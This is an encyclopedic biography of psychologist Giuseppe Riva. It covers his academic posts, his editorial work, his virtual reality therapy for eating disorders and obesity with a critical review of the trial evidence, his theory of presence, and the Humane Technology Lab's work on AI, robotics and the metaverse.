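# Giuseppe Riva: from virtual reality psychology to the Humane Technology Lab

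## Training, university posts and editorial work

Giuseppe Riva is an Italian psychologist at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan. In the 1990s he helped bring virtual reality into clinical psychology, and he now directs the university's Humane Technology Lab (HTLab), which studies the relation between human experience and technology. His recent work examines how artificial intelligence affects human thinking. He writes about this in journals and for the general public, as in *AI Is Changing the Way We Think*, an article for the online magazine Impakter. He and his colleagues have proposed the idea of "System 0", in which AI acts as an external layer of thinking that supplies material to a person's intuition and reflection.

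Before that, Riva spent almost three decades on an older technology, virtual reality (VR), a computer-generated environment that a user perceives from inside and can act in, usually through a headset. In *Realtà virtuali*, Riva and Gaggioli (2019) devote a chapter to its applications in design, teaching, scientific research, medicine, entertainment and marketing. Riva's own research has mostly concerned the medical applications. His field, cyberpsychology, is the study of how digital technologies affect thought, emotion and behaviour. Università Cattolica's *Cyberpsychology* places it within the psychology of new media. Cyberpsychologists study social networks, online behaviour and robots as well as VR, so moving from VR to chatbots is a smaller change than it may seem to outsiders.

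### Training and university posts

Riva's training is poorly documented. The title page of Wiederhold and Riva (2021), in *Annual Review of Cybertherapy and Telemedicine 2021*, lists his degrees as "Ph.D., M.S., M.A." He edits this yearbook with the American psychologist Brenda Wiederhold. His professional biographies omit the universities and years of his degrees and the subject of his doctorate. His documented career starts in 1996 with a hospital laboratory.

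Riva was promoted from associate to full professor at the Cattolica sometime between 2004 and about the end of 2012. Mediamatic's *Giuseppe Riva*, an undated biography from an Amsterdam arts organisation, lists him as a tenured associate professor of general psychology and communication psychology. It mentions a prize from 2004, so it dates from that year or later. IRMA's *Giuseppe Riva*, a biography from the Information Resources Management Association with figures from November 2012, lists him as full professor of the same two subjects.

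Later descriptions of the chair vary. Riva (2023) gave his post as full professor of general psychology on a slide in *Neuroscienze della Formazione a Distanza*, shown at a seminar on education in May 2023. Other descriptions give the subject as general and cognitive psychology, or as communication psychology and "psychotechnologies for wellbeing". These are probably the same professorship, named after different courses.

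By 2012 he also directed the university's Interactive Communication and Ergonomics of New Technologies laboratory (ICE-NET). Ergonomics is the study of how to fit tools to their users, and the laboratory's name describes fairly well Riva's early interest in how people communicate through machines and what makes a machine usable. Top Italian Scientists' *Giuseppe Riva*, an entry in an online ranking of researchers, still lists him as director of ICE-NET, but his own 2023 slide lists only the Humane Technology Lab (HTLab). He gave the Department of Psychology as his affiliation in the editorial of the 2020 yearbook, and HTLab a year later.

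### A laboratory inside a hospital

Riva founded and directs the hospital laboratory, the Applied Technology for Neuro-Psychology Laboratory (ATN-P Lab), which has been active since 1996 at the Istituto Auxologico Italiano. The institute runs several hospitals in northern Italy and is an IRCCS, a status the Italian state grants to hospitals that do research alongside treatment. Both older biographies put the laboratory in Verbania, a town on Lake Maggiore, but by 2021 Riva and his colleagues gave its address as Milan.

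A research hospital is an unusual place for a psychologist to work, and it explains much of what Riva went on to study. University departments can easily recruit students to report whether a virtual room feels real, but testing whether it helps someone with anorexia requires patients. A research hospital already treats patients whose diagnoses its physicians can confirm, and because they return to its clinic, researchers can see how they are doing months later. According to Top Italian Scientists, the ATN-P Lab works with healthy people and with patients who have psychiatric or neurological disorders.

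The 2020 yearbook gives examples of the research. Riva co-wrote two pilot studies of VR with anorexia patients and a paper on a VR test of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. Access to a hospital makes such work possible. Pilot studies are small and help researchers decide whether a larger trial is worth running, so their results are not conclusive.

### Journals, a conference and an association

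Riva has long edited alongside his research. When Mediamatic published its biography of him, he was associate editor of *CyberPsychology & Behavior*, since renamed *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. By May 2023 he was its European editor. He has also written a column for the journal called "CyberEurope". In February 2012 the journal published one instalment and two other pieces by him, according to a publication list on the site of JoVE, a video journal. In May 2021 he edited a special issue on social robots and their possible uses in business and health care.

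Much of Riva's published work appeared in the journal. Exaly, a bibliographic database, lists 558 papers by him and splits the journal into two entries because of a comma in the title. Together the two entries hold 179 papers, almost a third of the total. Such databases generally count columns and editorials as articles, so the number of research papers among them must be lower. The citation counts also suggest this, since the 144 papers in the larger entry average about ten citations each, while the other 35 average more than fifty. It is not improper for an editor to write for his own journal, and journals ordinarily pass an editor's research papers to a colleague for review. But because so much of Riva's work appeared in his own journal, the length of his publication list is an imperfect measure of outside approval.

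His second long-running editorial job is the *Annual Review of CyberTherapy and Telemedicine*, which he and Wiederhold lead as editors-in-chief. Cybertherapy means psychological treatment or rehabilitation with digital tools such as VR, and telemedicine is care at a distance. The Interactive Media Institute, a non-profit organisation in San Diego, publishes the yearbook. It is peer-reviewed, but its authors mostly write by invitation, and the circle of contributors and reviewers is fairly close-knit. The 2021 volume lists eleven reviewers, including Riva, and several of the others also worked at the Cattolica or wrote papers for the same volume. The contents range from controlled trials to protocols for studies that have not yet begun, so the yearbook is best read as a record of what the field is trying out. The editors acknowledge this in their preface, where they ask for cheaper equipment,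 attention to side effects, and more controlled studies that compare cybertherapy with traditional treatment.

Riva seems to have held two other editorships earlier in his career. Mediamatic lists him as editor-in-chief of *PsychNology*, an online journal about people and technology, and of *Emerging Communication*, a book series on communication technology. He left both off the short list of posts he showed in 2023.

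According to Mediamatic, Riva co-founded and co-chaired the CyberTherapy conference, which at first took place alongside a larger event, Medicine Meets Virtual Reality. By 2012 he chaired its scientific committee. The organisers planned to hold the 25th conference in Milan in September 2021 but moved it online. Wiederhold's Interactive Media Institute ran it with one of Riva's employers, the Auxologico, in partnership with the other, the Cattolica. According to an announcement in the 2020 yearbook, the conference usually drew professionals from more than twenty countries.

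Riva was also president of the International Association of CyberPsychology, Training, and Rehabilitation in 2012 and in May 2023, though it is unclear whether he served continuously. Through the journal, the yearbook, the conference and the association, he has had unusual influence over what counts as cyberpsychology in Europe. Hardly any psychologists worked on VR in the mid-1990s, so someone had to create them, but some of his recognition has come from bodies he helped to set up. In 2007, for example, the CyberTherapy conference gave him its prize for excellence in research.

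### Long-term collaborators

Wiederhold has been his closest partner in this work outside Italy. She is a clinical psychologist certified in biofeedback and neurofeedback, which let patients watch signals from their own body or brain and learn to influence them. She has worked at the Virtual Reality Medical Center in California and at a sister institute in Brussels, and she has long been editor-in-chief of *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, the journal for which Riva is European editor. Her research overlaps with his more in method than in subject, since she has worked on anxiety and trauma while he has concentrated on eating disorders and obesity. She co-authored a study in the 2020 yearbook on whether changes in heart rate during VR can predict how patients with post-traumatic stress disorder respond to treatment.

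Riva and Wiederhold have written a good deal together, often with the same Italian colleagues. Their editorial in *Annual Review of Cybertherapy and Telemedicine 2020* (Wiederhold and Riva, 2021) brought AI into Riva's clinical work several years before System 0. A VR system can record a patient's movements and bodily reactions, which the editorial calls "digital biomarkers". It proposes that a machine-learning program could find patterns in these data, and that clinicians could then adjust the treatment to each patient instead of giving everyone the same sessions. No trial supported the proposal. The editorial treats AI only as a tool for the therapist, and the concern about how AI affects its users came later. The next year's editorial discussed the metaverse, a shared environment that links physical and digital space, and the combination of VR with devices that simulate sensations from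 inside the body.

Andrea Gaggioli, co-author of *Realtà virtuali*, has worked with Riva at the Cattolica and the ATN-P Lab. The page *Giuseppe Riva* on Neurotree, a user-edited academic family tree, lists Gaggioli as Riva's former graduate student.

Pietro Cipresso studied economics at Bocconi University, mainly statistics and operational research, and took a doctorate at IULM University with a dissertation on computational communication and emotions, according to IRMA's *Pietro Cipresso*. He then became senior researcher and chief technical officer at the ATN-P Lab, which needed someone who could analyse the heart rates and movements it recorded.

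Fabrizia Mantovani works in a department of educational sciences at the University of Milano-Bicocca. She co-wrote the 2020 editorial on VR and AI, and in 2024 she published with Riva and Wiederhold on "psychomatics", a framework for comparing artificial minds with human ones. Riva has thus written some of his recent work on AI with people he had worked with on VR.

### Prizes and citation counts

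Riva's most important award is the Aristotle Prize of the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), which he received in Brighton on 6 July 2023, during the European Congress of Psychology. The prize dates from 1995. EFPA's *Aristotle Prize 2023 goes to Prof. Giuseppe RIVA (Italy)* lists his international contribution to psychology, his publications and his conference work among the reasons for the award. Gazzotti reports in *The Aristotle Prize to Giuseppe Riva* that the Italian Association of Psychologists nominated him. The Aristotle Prize carries more weight than the 2007 conference prize because the federation covers the whole of psychology and is independent of Riva's own network.

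Other awards were for specific projects. A telemedicine project came second out of 117 at the eHealth Award in 2004, and the ATN-P Lab won Laval Virtual awards for VR applications in 2005 and 2007. Covid Feel Good, a free set of meditations in a virtual garden for people under strain during the pandemic, later won the eHealth4All Award, according to Università Cattolica's *Professor Giuseppe Riva guest of the television program Elisir*.

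Biographies of Riva also cite publication and citation counts. According to IRMA, as of November 2012 he had more peer-reviewed publications on virtual reality than anyone else in the world, which may well be right. His citation totals are harder to interpret because they differ almost fivefold between databases.

| Source | Publications | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaly | 558 | 13,938 | 59 |
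| Rankless, 2025, "indexed" only | 618 | 18,500 | not given |
| Rankless, 2026, "indexed" only | 688 | 21,700 | not given |
| ResearchGate, May 2021 | 1,072 | 24,144 | not given |
| Rankless, 2026, all records | 1,400 | 40,800 | not given |
| Top Italian Scientists, 2026 | not given | 65,718 | 130 |

A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of their publications have at least *h* citations each. An index of 130 therefore means that 130 publications have at least 130 citations each.

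The citation totals differ mostly because databases have different rules for what counts as a publication or a citation. Rankless' *Giuseppe Riva* gives two totals, both from the open database OpenAlex. The higher total, 40,800, includes everything. The lower, 21,700, covers about half of the publications and counts a citation only if it comes from an indexed paper that has itself been cited. Top Italian Scientists gives a much higher number without naming its source. That number probably comes from Google Scholar, which also counts citations in theses, books, preprints and conference papers.

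Rankless also warns that OpenAlex's records are incomplete and don't always distinguish between authors. Riva is a common surname in Lombardy, and a Paolo Riva at Milano-Bicocca works on similar subjects. Rankless lists *SHILAP Revista de lepidopterología*, a journal about butterflies and moths, among Giuseppe Riva's journals, which is almost certainly a mistake in the data.

Even the lowest count puts him among the most cited people in his field, and Exaly ranks him in the top half per cent of authors for citations. These totals are decent evidence that other researchers know his work and find it useful to cite, but much weaker evidence of its quality. A review article can collect hundreds of citations without reporting a new result, and a paper with eight authors adds its full count to each author's total. Databases also count a citation the same way whether the citing author confirmed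 a finding, disputed it or mentioned it in passing. Evidence on whether VR helps patients has to come from clinical trials.

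## Virtual reality therapy and the theory of presence, 1996 to 2020

People with anorexia can be dangerously thin and still feel fat. This is one of the hardest parts of the illness to treat, because patients can't distinguish the false impression from what they really see and feel. Riva, Alcañiz and colleagues (2004), in *Virtual Reality in Mental Health*, describe the problem as a bias in how people notice and remember information about their bodies. The bias is automatic, so arguing with patients about their size usually doesn't help and sometimes makes them more defensive.

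Therapists already had two ways of working on body image. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), patients learned to question their beliefs about their appearance and change the related habits. Feminist therapists used more experiential methods, such as guided imagery, movement and dance. According to Riva and his colleagues, both approaches could work, but they required many months and a committed patient. Riva hoped that VR could combine them in a single experience.

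### Experiential cognitive therapy

Experiential cognitive therapy, Riva's treatment for eating disorders and obesity, adds VR sessions to CBT. *Virtual Reality for Enhancing the Cognitive Behavioral Treatment of Obesity* (Cesa, Manzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a version for women with obesity and binge eating disorder, a condition in which people repeatedly eat very large amounts and feel unable to stop. The women spent six weeks in hospital on a low-calorie diet, with exercise, nutrition groups and psychological support. After the first week they began 15 extra sessions, five in a group and ten in VR, one-on-one with a therapist.

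A VR session lasted an hour. The therapist could choose from 14 virtual environments, including a home, a supermarket, a restaurant, a swimming pool and a beach, and two areas where patients compared images of bodies. In the first session, the therapist looked for situations that triggered the patient's abnormal eating. Later, patient and therapist worked out why she ate in those situations, and she practised handling them, for example by facing tempting food without bingeing or trying a new response to a difficult conversation. Other exercises dealt with how she experienced her own body.

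Much of this is ordinary CBT delivered in VR. Without VR, a patient mostly talks about the supermarket or imagines it, then has to cope with the real one alone. In VR she can practise with the therapist beside her and repeat the scene as often as she needs. Riva and his colleagues call VR an intermediate step between the therapist's office and the real world, because nothing the patient fears can actually happen there. They also claimed, more speculatively, that moving through a virtual world changes a person's unconscious sense of her body and so makes that sense easier to correct.

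The first evidence came from a single patient, a 22-year-old university student whom Riva, Bacchetta and colleagues treated in hospital and described in *Virtual reality based experiential cognitive treatment of anorexia nervosa* (1999). By the end of treatment she was more aware of her body, less dissatisfied with it and highly motivated to change. *Experiential cognitive therapy in anorexia nervosa* (1998) had already illustrated the phases of the treatment with a patient of the same age, probably the same woman. A single case can show that a treatment is feasible, but she also received other hospital care, and nobody can say how she would have done without VR. Three small trials followed, two with binge eaters (25 and 20 patients) and one with 18 people with obesity. These patients had also improved by the time they left hospital.

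Equipment was an obstacle. In the early 2000s patients wore a head-mounted display and used a two-button joystick to walk in the direction they turned their heads. By 2004 a basic display with head tracking cost less than $1,200, about a tenth of the price of similar displays two years earlier. Software remained a problem because few clinics could employ a programmer, so Riva's group released NeuroVR, a free, open-source program with ready-made scenes that therapists could adapt to a patient. The first version dates from about 2007, and the group used NeuroVR in its later trials.

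### The allocentric lock

Around 2011 Riva began to explain the treatment with a theory of why patients misperceive their bodies. People can experience or remember an event egocentrically, through their own eyes, or allocentrically, seeing themselves from outside as an onlooker would. According to the theory, the brain normally uses current egocentric information to update its stored allocentric picture of the body. Riva's "allocentric lock" hypothesis is that this updating fails in some patients, so they stay tied to an old picture they hate.

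Suppose a woman's boyfriend teased her about her weight in a school corridor. (The treatment protocol uses a similar example.) She remembers the scene as an onlooker would, seeing people laugh at a fat girl. Years later she diets and loses a lot of weight. She can tell from her loose clothes and the scales, but she still feels like the girl in the corridor. She concludes either that she must diet harder or that dieting is pointless. On Riva's account, the first conclusion can lead towards anorexia and the second towards bingeing and obesity.

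Treatment would start with an interview in which she describes the memory in detail and says what it means to her. Her therapist then rebuilds the corridor in NeuroVR. She first relives the scene through her own eyes, without seeing her body, and talks about what would have needed to happen for her to feel better. The therapist may ask her to replace words like "obese" and "hateful" with neutral descriptions. Then she goes through the scene again from outside, where she sees her own figure in the corridor, reassures it and answers the criticism. The method adapts imagery rescripting, an older technique in which patients revisit a painful memory in their imagination and change its meaning.

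*Out of my real body* (Riva, 2014) adds a cultural explanation. Riva argues that Western societies value how a body looks above how it feels or what it can do, so people learn to watch themselves from outside. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole cause, since most people who grow up with these ideals don't develop an eating disorder.

The direct evidence for a lock is mixed. *Neurobiology of Anorexia Nervosa* cites brain-imaging studies that suggest people with anorexia have trouble combining different kinds of information about the body. But according to *The multisensory mind*, a 2023 systematic review, the brain findings on eating disorders are still contradictory and limited. Starvation may also change the brain, so a difference between patients and healthy people could be a result of the illness.

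The hypothesis would be weakened if new perceptions easily corrected patients' picture of their bodies. Keizer, van Elburg and colleagues (2016) came close to testing this. They used VR to give women with anorexia the illusion of having a body of healthy weight, which changed the women's estimates of their own size. The researchers concluded that the disturbance is flexible. Riva (2017) replied in a journal letter, *Virtual reality in the treatment of eating and weight disorders*, that the longest follow-up in such work was only two hours and that the effects of these illusions are generally temporary. That is a fair point, but it weakens the metaphor of a lock, since a locked picture would not change even for two hours. A stronger test would follow patients for months and check whether those whose body memory changed were also the ones who recovered.

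In *From avatars to body swapping*, Serino, Polli and Riva (2018) tried the same kind of illusion as a treatment for one patient with anorexia, over three sessions. She was also receiving other treatment, so her case can't settle the question either.

### Trials in obesity and binge eating

The better evidence on the treatment comes from two randomised trials at the Istituto Auxologico. Cesa and colleagues assigned 90 women with severe obesity and binge eating disorder to three groups. The first had only the six-week hospital programme, the second also had 15 sessions of standard CBT, and the third had experiential cognitive therapy in place of the CBT. Twenty-four women dropped out before the end of treatment, and another 22 provided no data a year later, which left 44.

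All three groups lost six to seven kilograms in hospital. A year later, the VR group had lost about another kilogram on average, the CBT group had regained one and a half, and the hospital-only group had regained more than four. These averages include the women the researchers couldn't reach, each of whom they assumed had regained 3.6 kilograms. The others reported their own weight by post.

Manzoni, Cesa and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Reality-Enhanced Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Morbid Obesity*, repeated the comparison with 163 severely obese women. Again the groups did equally well in hospital but differed later. The table gives the share of women in each trial who, after a year, had kept off the weight they lost in hospital or had lost more.

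| Trial | CBT with VR | CBT | Hospital programme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesa and colleagues | 44% | 40% | 11% |
| Manzoni and colleagues | 48% | 29% | 11% |

Psychological treatment of either kind seems to have helped these women keep the weight off. It is much less clear whether VR added anything. In the first trial, the result was 12 of 27 women for VR and 8 of 20 for CBT, which is no real difference. The difference was larger in the second trial, but if the two treatments were equally good, a gap at least that big would turn up by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), and researchers usually want less than 5%. The same team ran both trials, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

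VR made no detectable difference to bingeing. In the first trial all the women had stopped bingeing when they left hospital, but a year later some women in each of the three groups had started again, with no significant difference between the groups. Cesa and colleagues suggest this was because both therapies taught the same techniques for problem eating. However, only the VR group became significantly less likely to avoid situations that made them worry about their appearance, such as wearing tight clothes or going out.

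The trial also found that satisfaction with the body improved in all three groups, including the women who had neither CBT nor VR. If these patients were locked into an old picture of themselves, as the allocentric lock hypothesis proposes, losing weight in hospital shouldn't have made them feel so much better about their bodies. The improvement might not have lasted, but too few women answered the questionnaires a year later to tell. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't test the lock directly.

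Riva has overstated these results. *Virtual reality in the assessment, understanding, and treatment of mental health disorders* (Freeman, Reeve and colleagues, 2017) found few methodologically strong studies of VR for eating disorders. Riva replied in his 2017 letter that this was no longer true, because three randomised trials had shown VR to be more effective than CBT after a year. Two of the three were the Auxologico trials, neither of which clearly showed this advantage.

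Riva was more careful in *Virtual reality in the treatment of eating disorders* (Riva, Malighetti and Serino, 2021), which claims only a "possible advantage" over CBT for bulimia and binge eating disorder. But the review describes all 163 women in the second trial as binge eaters, although the trial's abstract describes them only as morbidly obese. Part of its case for bulimia is a study of 24 patients that compared CBT plus VR with hospital care alone, so it can't separate the effect of VR from the effect of CBT.

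Recent reviews by other researchers are moderately encouraging. In *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar (2026) found 41 randomised trials of VR therapy, but only four on eating disorders, three of them from Riva's group. They conclude that VR can match standard therapy, and sometimes do better on body image and reactions to food, but that the evidence is limited in size and scope. Their account of the first Auxologico trial is inconsistent. They report no significant difference in weight loss in a table, but write in the text that the VR group kept off significantly more weight. Both statements have some basis in the trial, so neither deserves much confidence.

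The fourth trial in that review is probably the best evidence that VR can help with bingeing. Its 64 patients had bulimia or binge eating disorder and were still bingeing after a course of CBT. They received either six more CBT sessions or six sessions of exposure to virtual food. The VR group improved more, and the advantage lasted for six months. The exposure is meant to weaken the link between seeing food and craving it, so its success is not evidence for or against the allocentric lock.

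*Virtual Reality Interventions in Obesity and Eating Disorders* (2026), by Alharbi, Himmerich and Treasure at King's College London, combined four randomised trials in obesity and found a modest benefit for VR on weight and related measures. The effect size was 0.35, between the conventional thresholds for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). The analysis compared VR with control groups in general, so VR isn't necessarily better than CBT. The reviewers ask for larger trials.

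The evidence for anorexia, where Riva started, is weaker. *Virtual Reality Body Exposure and Attentional Bias Modification* (2026) reports a study of 75 adolescent girls with anorexia, some of whom looked at a virtual version of their body in a mirror in addition to their usual treatment. Anxiety and fear of gaining weight fell more in this group than with usual treatment alone, but weight and most lasting symptoms didn't change. VR looks like a reasonable addition to treatment for binge eating and obesity, but is still experimental for anorexia.

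### What presence is

This kind of treatment depends on patients reacting to a simulated supermarket or corridor somewhat as they would to a real one. Researchers usually explain this reaction by presence, the feeling of being inside an environment, real or virtual. Older accounts describe presence as "being there" and attribute it mainly to good equipment, so a sharper display or faster head tracking should produce more of it. Riva thought this was too narrow, because people also feel present in the ordinary world, without equipment, and less present when they daydream.

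In *The Layers of Presence* (2004), Riva, John Waterworth and Eva Waterworth proposed that presence evolved to help animals tell themselves apart from their surroundings, and real events from imagined ones. They divided it into three layers, following the neurologist Antonio Damasio's division of the self:

- Proto presence is the sense of where one's body ends and the world begins. It depends on movements and sensations matching, so a headset that lags behind the user's head disturbs it.
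- Core presence is awareness of what is happening here and now, as opposed to what one is remembering or imagining.
- Extended presence depends on whether events matter to the person. A virtual cake may matter a great deal to someone who binges and hardly at all to someone who doesn't.

On this view, presence is strongest when all three layers focus on the same thing. This would explain how a crude simulation can strongly affect a patient if it deals with something she cares about.

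Riva later connected presence to action. In *From Intention to Action* (2011), he and the Waterworths, with Fabrizia Mantovani, argued that people feel present where they can carry out their intentions without thinking about how. Each layer of presence now corresponds to a kind of intention. A patient in a virtual supermarket might have a long-term goal (to stop bingeing), an immediate one (to leave the biscuits on the shelf) and the intention behind a single hand movement. If she has to stop and work out which joystick button to press, her presence falls. Designers may therefore increase presence more by giving users something worthwhile to do than by improving the graphics.

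In the best-known experiment from this work, *Affective Interactions Using Virtual Reality* (2007), Riva and his colleagues tested 61 people with three versions of a virtual park, one designed to cause anxiety, one to relax and one to be neutral. They kept the layout the same and changed the mood through light, sound and textures. The anxious and relaxing parks had the intended effects, and people reported more presence in them than in the neutral one. Their emotions also varied with how present they felt. The researchers concluded that presence and emotion reinforce each other.

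Mel Slater, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2017 review that Riva criticised, has a rival account of presence. In 2009 he divided it into two illusions. "Place illusion" is the feeling of being in the place shown, and it depends on whether the view changes as it would in reality when the user turns or bends down. "Plausibility illusion" is the feeling that the events are really happening. Slater keeps both separate from emotional involvement, so someone can be fully present in a boring room.

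In Riva's theory, a neutral park produces less presence because less in it matters to the visitor. Slater could reply that visitors to the neutral park felt just as much "there" but gave lower ratings because they were less interested. The 2007 results fit Riva's theory, but ratings of presence can't rule out Slater's explanation, because people may not separate presence from interest when they fill in a questionnaire.

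Riva brought presence and the body together in *Neuroscience of Virtual Reality* (2019), written with Brenda Wiederhold and Fabrizia Mantovani. The paper starts from the theory that the brain controls the body by running a simulation of it, which predicts what the person will sense next and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. A VR system also keeps a model of the user's body and the space around it, which it uses to work out what the user should see after each movement. Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani argue that VR is effective because it works the same way as the brain. On this view, the allocentric lock is a prediction that has stopped correcting itself, and VR can give the brain evidence against it. Riva had already proposed using sound and vibration to stimulate the chest and stomach, which would add sensations from inside the body.

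This is an attractive way to connect the work, and it gives researchers something to build, but two systems can work alike without one being able to repair the other. The paper also concludes, from a survey of 25 reviews, that VR compares favourably with existing treatments for eating and weight disorders. The Auxologico trials do not support so strong a conclusion.

### COVID Feel Good

During the pandemic, Riva's group used VR to help people without a psychiatric diagnosis cope with isolation. In their one-week self-help programme, COVID Feel Good, users watch "The Secret Garden" once a day. This ten-minute 360-degree video shows a Japanese garden while a voice guides them through relaxation. Then they do a short exercise with another person, who can take part remotely. On one day they write down five things they value in themselves, and on another they name the five most important people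 in their lives.

Riva, Bernardelli and colleagues (2021), in *A Virtual Reality-Based Self-Help Intervention for Dealing with the Psychological Distress*, tested the programme with 40 people in Italy in June and July 2020. They had no separate control group, so they compared the week of the programme with the week of waiting before it. During the programme, stress and depression fell and people felt more connected to others. These gains were still present two weeks later. Hopelessness and fear of the virus didn't fall significantly. In Germany, Meyer, Kaesler and colleagues (2022), in *COVID Feel Good*, found similar results with 38 people.

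In *Effectiveness of a Virtual-Reality-Based Self-Help Intervention for Lowering the Psychological Burden*, Farahimanesh, Serino and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in Iran, randomly assigning 60 people to the programme or to no treatment. On a 40-point scale, average stress fell from 36.7 to 32.3 in the programme group and hardly changed in the control group. Anxiety and fear of the virus also fell. Depression fell by a statistically significant but tiny amount, from 6.6 to 6.0 points, and hopelessness again stayed about the same. Because the control group received no treatment, the trial can't show whether the garden helped or whether any pleasant daily routine with a friend would have worked as well.

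The Italian study gives some reason to doubt that the VR was essential. Eighteen people watched the video in a cheap cardboard headset and 22 watched it on YouTube, and the two groups improved about equally. Participants chose the format themselves and the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the headset. Still, the result suited a free programme meant to reach as many people as possible, since anyone with a smartphone could take part.

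## The Humane Technology Lab and Riva's public role since 2021

The pandemic moved offices, schools and family visits onto screens, and Riva began to write more about how digital technology affects people in general. On 10 June 2021 the Università Cattolica presented its "new Humane Technology Lab" in an online seminar, *Is there such a thing as digital wisdom?* Riva spoke as the lab's director, alongside Ciro De Florio, who teaches logic and the philosophy of science at the university, and Lucilla Sioli, then the European Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

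### The lab and its networks

HTLab has a much wider remit than the hospital laboratory Riva has run since 1996. According to Humane Technology Lab's *The Laboratory*, it studies the psychological, educational, economic, legal and philosophical sides of digital technology, especially AI and robotics. Its Scientific Council includes Antonella Marchetti, a psychologist at the Cattolica.

The lab also aims to explain this research to the public. Humane Technology Lab lists 25 public events between June 2021 and May 2025, and their subjects followed the news quite closely. In spring 2023 there were events on work, education and communication in the metaverse. In 2024 nearly all were about AI, including its use in election campaigns and facial recognition.

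Near the end of its first year, HTLab joined CLAIRE, a European network of AI research laboratories. According to Humane Technology Lab's *HTLab joins CLAIRE and the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, the network included 435 laboratories and institutions in 37 countries, and the Cattolica was the first Italian "non-technological" university to join. The main practical benefit for such a university is probably contact with people who build AI systems.

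At about the same time the university, through HTLab, became a supporter of the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed the call in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian ministry for innovation. Its principles include transparency, inclusion, impartiality and privacy, but they are voluntary, and supporters face no penalty for ignoring them. In May 2022 the academy's president, Vincenzo Paglia, took part in Università Cattolica's conference on the human side of digital technologies, where HTLab presented its first book.

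### Three books on humane technology

That book was *Humane Robotics* (2022), which Riva edited with Marchetti. The university's press, Vita e Pensiero, published it and the two volumes that followed. The Humane Technology Lab describes it as a book about the experience that people and robots share, including how people think and feel around robots, and about the uses of robots in fields such as medicine and agriculture. In one chapter, *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues asked whether a robot could influence how much risk people take. Volunteers earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen, and lost it if the balloon burst. They took more risks when a robot urged them on than when they played alone or beside a silent robot, so even a robot that works perfectly can be bad for the person using it.

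The second book, *Humane Metaverse* (2024), grew out of an interest Riva had already explained to newspaper readers. In *Sono Einstein (oppure Hitler)*, a February 2022 article for the cultural weekly La Lettura, he described a metaverse that joins the physical and digital worlds. Someone wearing lightweight glasses all day might switch on a virtual washing machine to start the real one at home. Riva called television and social media "persuasive" technologies because they influence what people do, and the metaverse "transformative" because it could also change how people think and what they take to be real.

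His main example was an experiment in which Donna Banakou and her colleagues gave people the virtual body of Albert Einstein. Riva exaggerated when he wrote that they became significantly more intelligent, since they did better on one test of planning, and mostly if they had low self-esteem. If a virtual body can change people for the better, he asked, what would happen if someone used the same technique to bring back Hitler? That worry doesn't depend on the size of the effect in the experiment. He also warned that companies could learn far more about users in the metaverse than on social media, and called for regulation, probably above the level of individual countries.

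Riva edited *Humane Metaverse* with Daniela Villani, also a professor at the Cattolica. According to the Humane Technology Lab's *Humane Metaverse*, the editors want virtual worlds to enrich ordinary life without weakening people's connection to it. *Toward a Humane Metaverse* (Riva, Wiederhold and Villani, 2024) discusses the same dangers, including unequal access, misplaced trust and the erosion of social and physical reality. HTLab subtitled its April 2025 event on the subject "the future beyond the hype", which suggests that the excitement of 2022 had passed.

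The third book, *Humane Artificial Intelligence*, came out in December 2025 in print and as a free download. Riva edited it with Massimo Chiriatti, chief technology and innovation officer at Lenovo Italy and one of his collaborators on System 0. According to the Humane Technology Lab, they argue that developers focus too much on efficiency and should design AI around well-being, autonomy and ethical values. In an afterword, the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti adds that this requires "algor-ethics", his term for an ethics that programmers can translate into computational language.

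*Humane Artificial Intelligence* ranges from philosophy to radiology. Riva, Wiederhold and Sauro Succi contributed *Zero Sales Resistance*, a chapter on the "dark side" of big data and AI. The title refers to the fear that a seller who knows enough about a customer could leave them unable to say no. Riva also co-wrote a more hopeful chapter that describes AI as a "game-changer" for mental health care. The two chapters are compatible, because a program that can recognise when a person is vulnerable could help either a therapist or a salesman.

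The term "humane" overlaps with the more common "human-centred", but makes it clearer that a product should be good for its users. In product design, human-centred usually means that designers study users and adapt the product to them. A video app could meet this standard and still keep teenagers awake late into the night, since its designers may know well what teenagers like to watch. However, many people who write about human-centred AI already include well-being, autonomy and rights in the term, and the subtitle of *Humane Robotics* combines the two as "humane-centered". In *Humane artificial intelligence*, Riva and Chiriatti (2025) emphasise that several disciplines must work together, which is sensible but hardly unique to their approach. The word "humane" is a useful reminder of what to aim for, but it would be more useful if HTLab turned it into a test that a product could fail.

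### Why a video meeting is not a place

Riva's most distinctive argument from these years is about place. In *Surviving COVID-19* (2021), he, Wiederhold and Fabrizia Mantovani asked what people lose when work and teaching move to video. In ordinary offices and schools, people go to a dedicated place, a boss or teacher guides them, and they share the work with colleagues or classmates. The three researchers argued that video disrupts the brain processes on which each of these features depends, and that simply moving old routines onto a video platform could erode company cultures and school communities in the long term.

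The argument about the first feature concerns what Riva calls "GPS neurons", brain cells that respond to where a person is. Some become active near a boundary such as a wall. These cells help people find their way, and Riva writes in La Lettura that they also help build autobiographical memory. People remember events partly by where they happened, and on his account their identities grow out of these memories. For example, someone feels like a student partly because they go to a school.

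An employee who spends the day on video calls in her kitchen sees her colleagues on the screen but can move only around the kitchen, so according to Riva her brain places her there. This matches his earlier theory of presence, in which people feel present where they can act. Because all her meetings happen in the kitchen, her memory has little to tell them apart, and by evening the day feels empty. Riva calls video platforms "non-places", the anthropologist Marc Augé's term for spaces that people pass through without forming a shared identity. He thinks VR can avoid the problem because users can move around in it.

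Riva (2023), in *Neuroscience of distance learning*, applied the idea to education. He argued that "placelessness" can weaken memories of events and make burnout more likely, and that the lack of direct eye contact makes it harder for a group to pay attention together. As a partial remedy, he proposed building online courses around communities with shared knowledge and interests.

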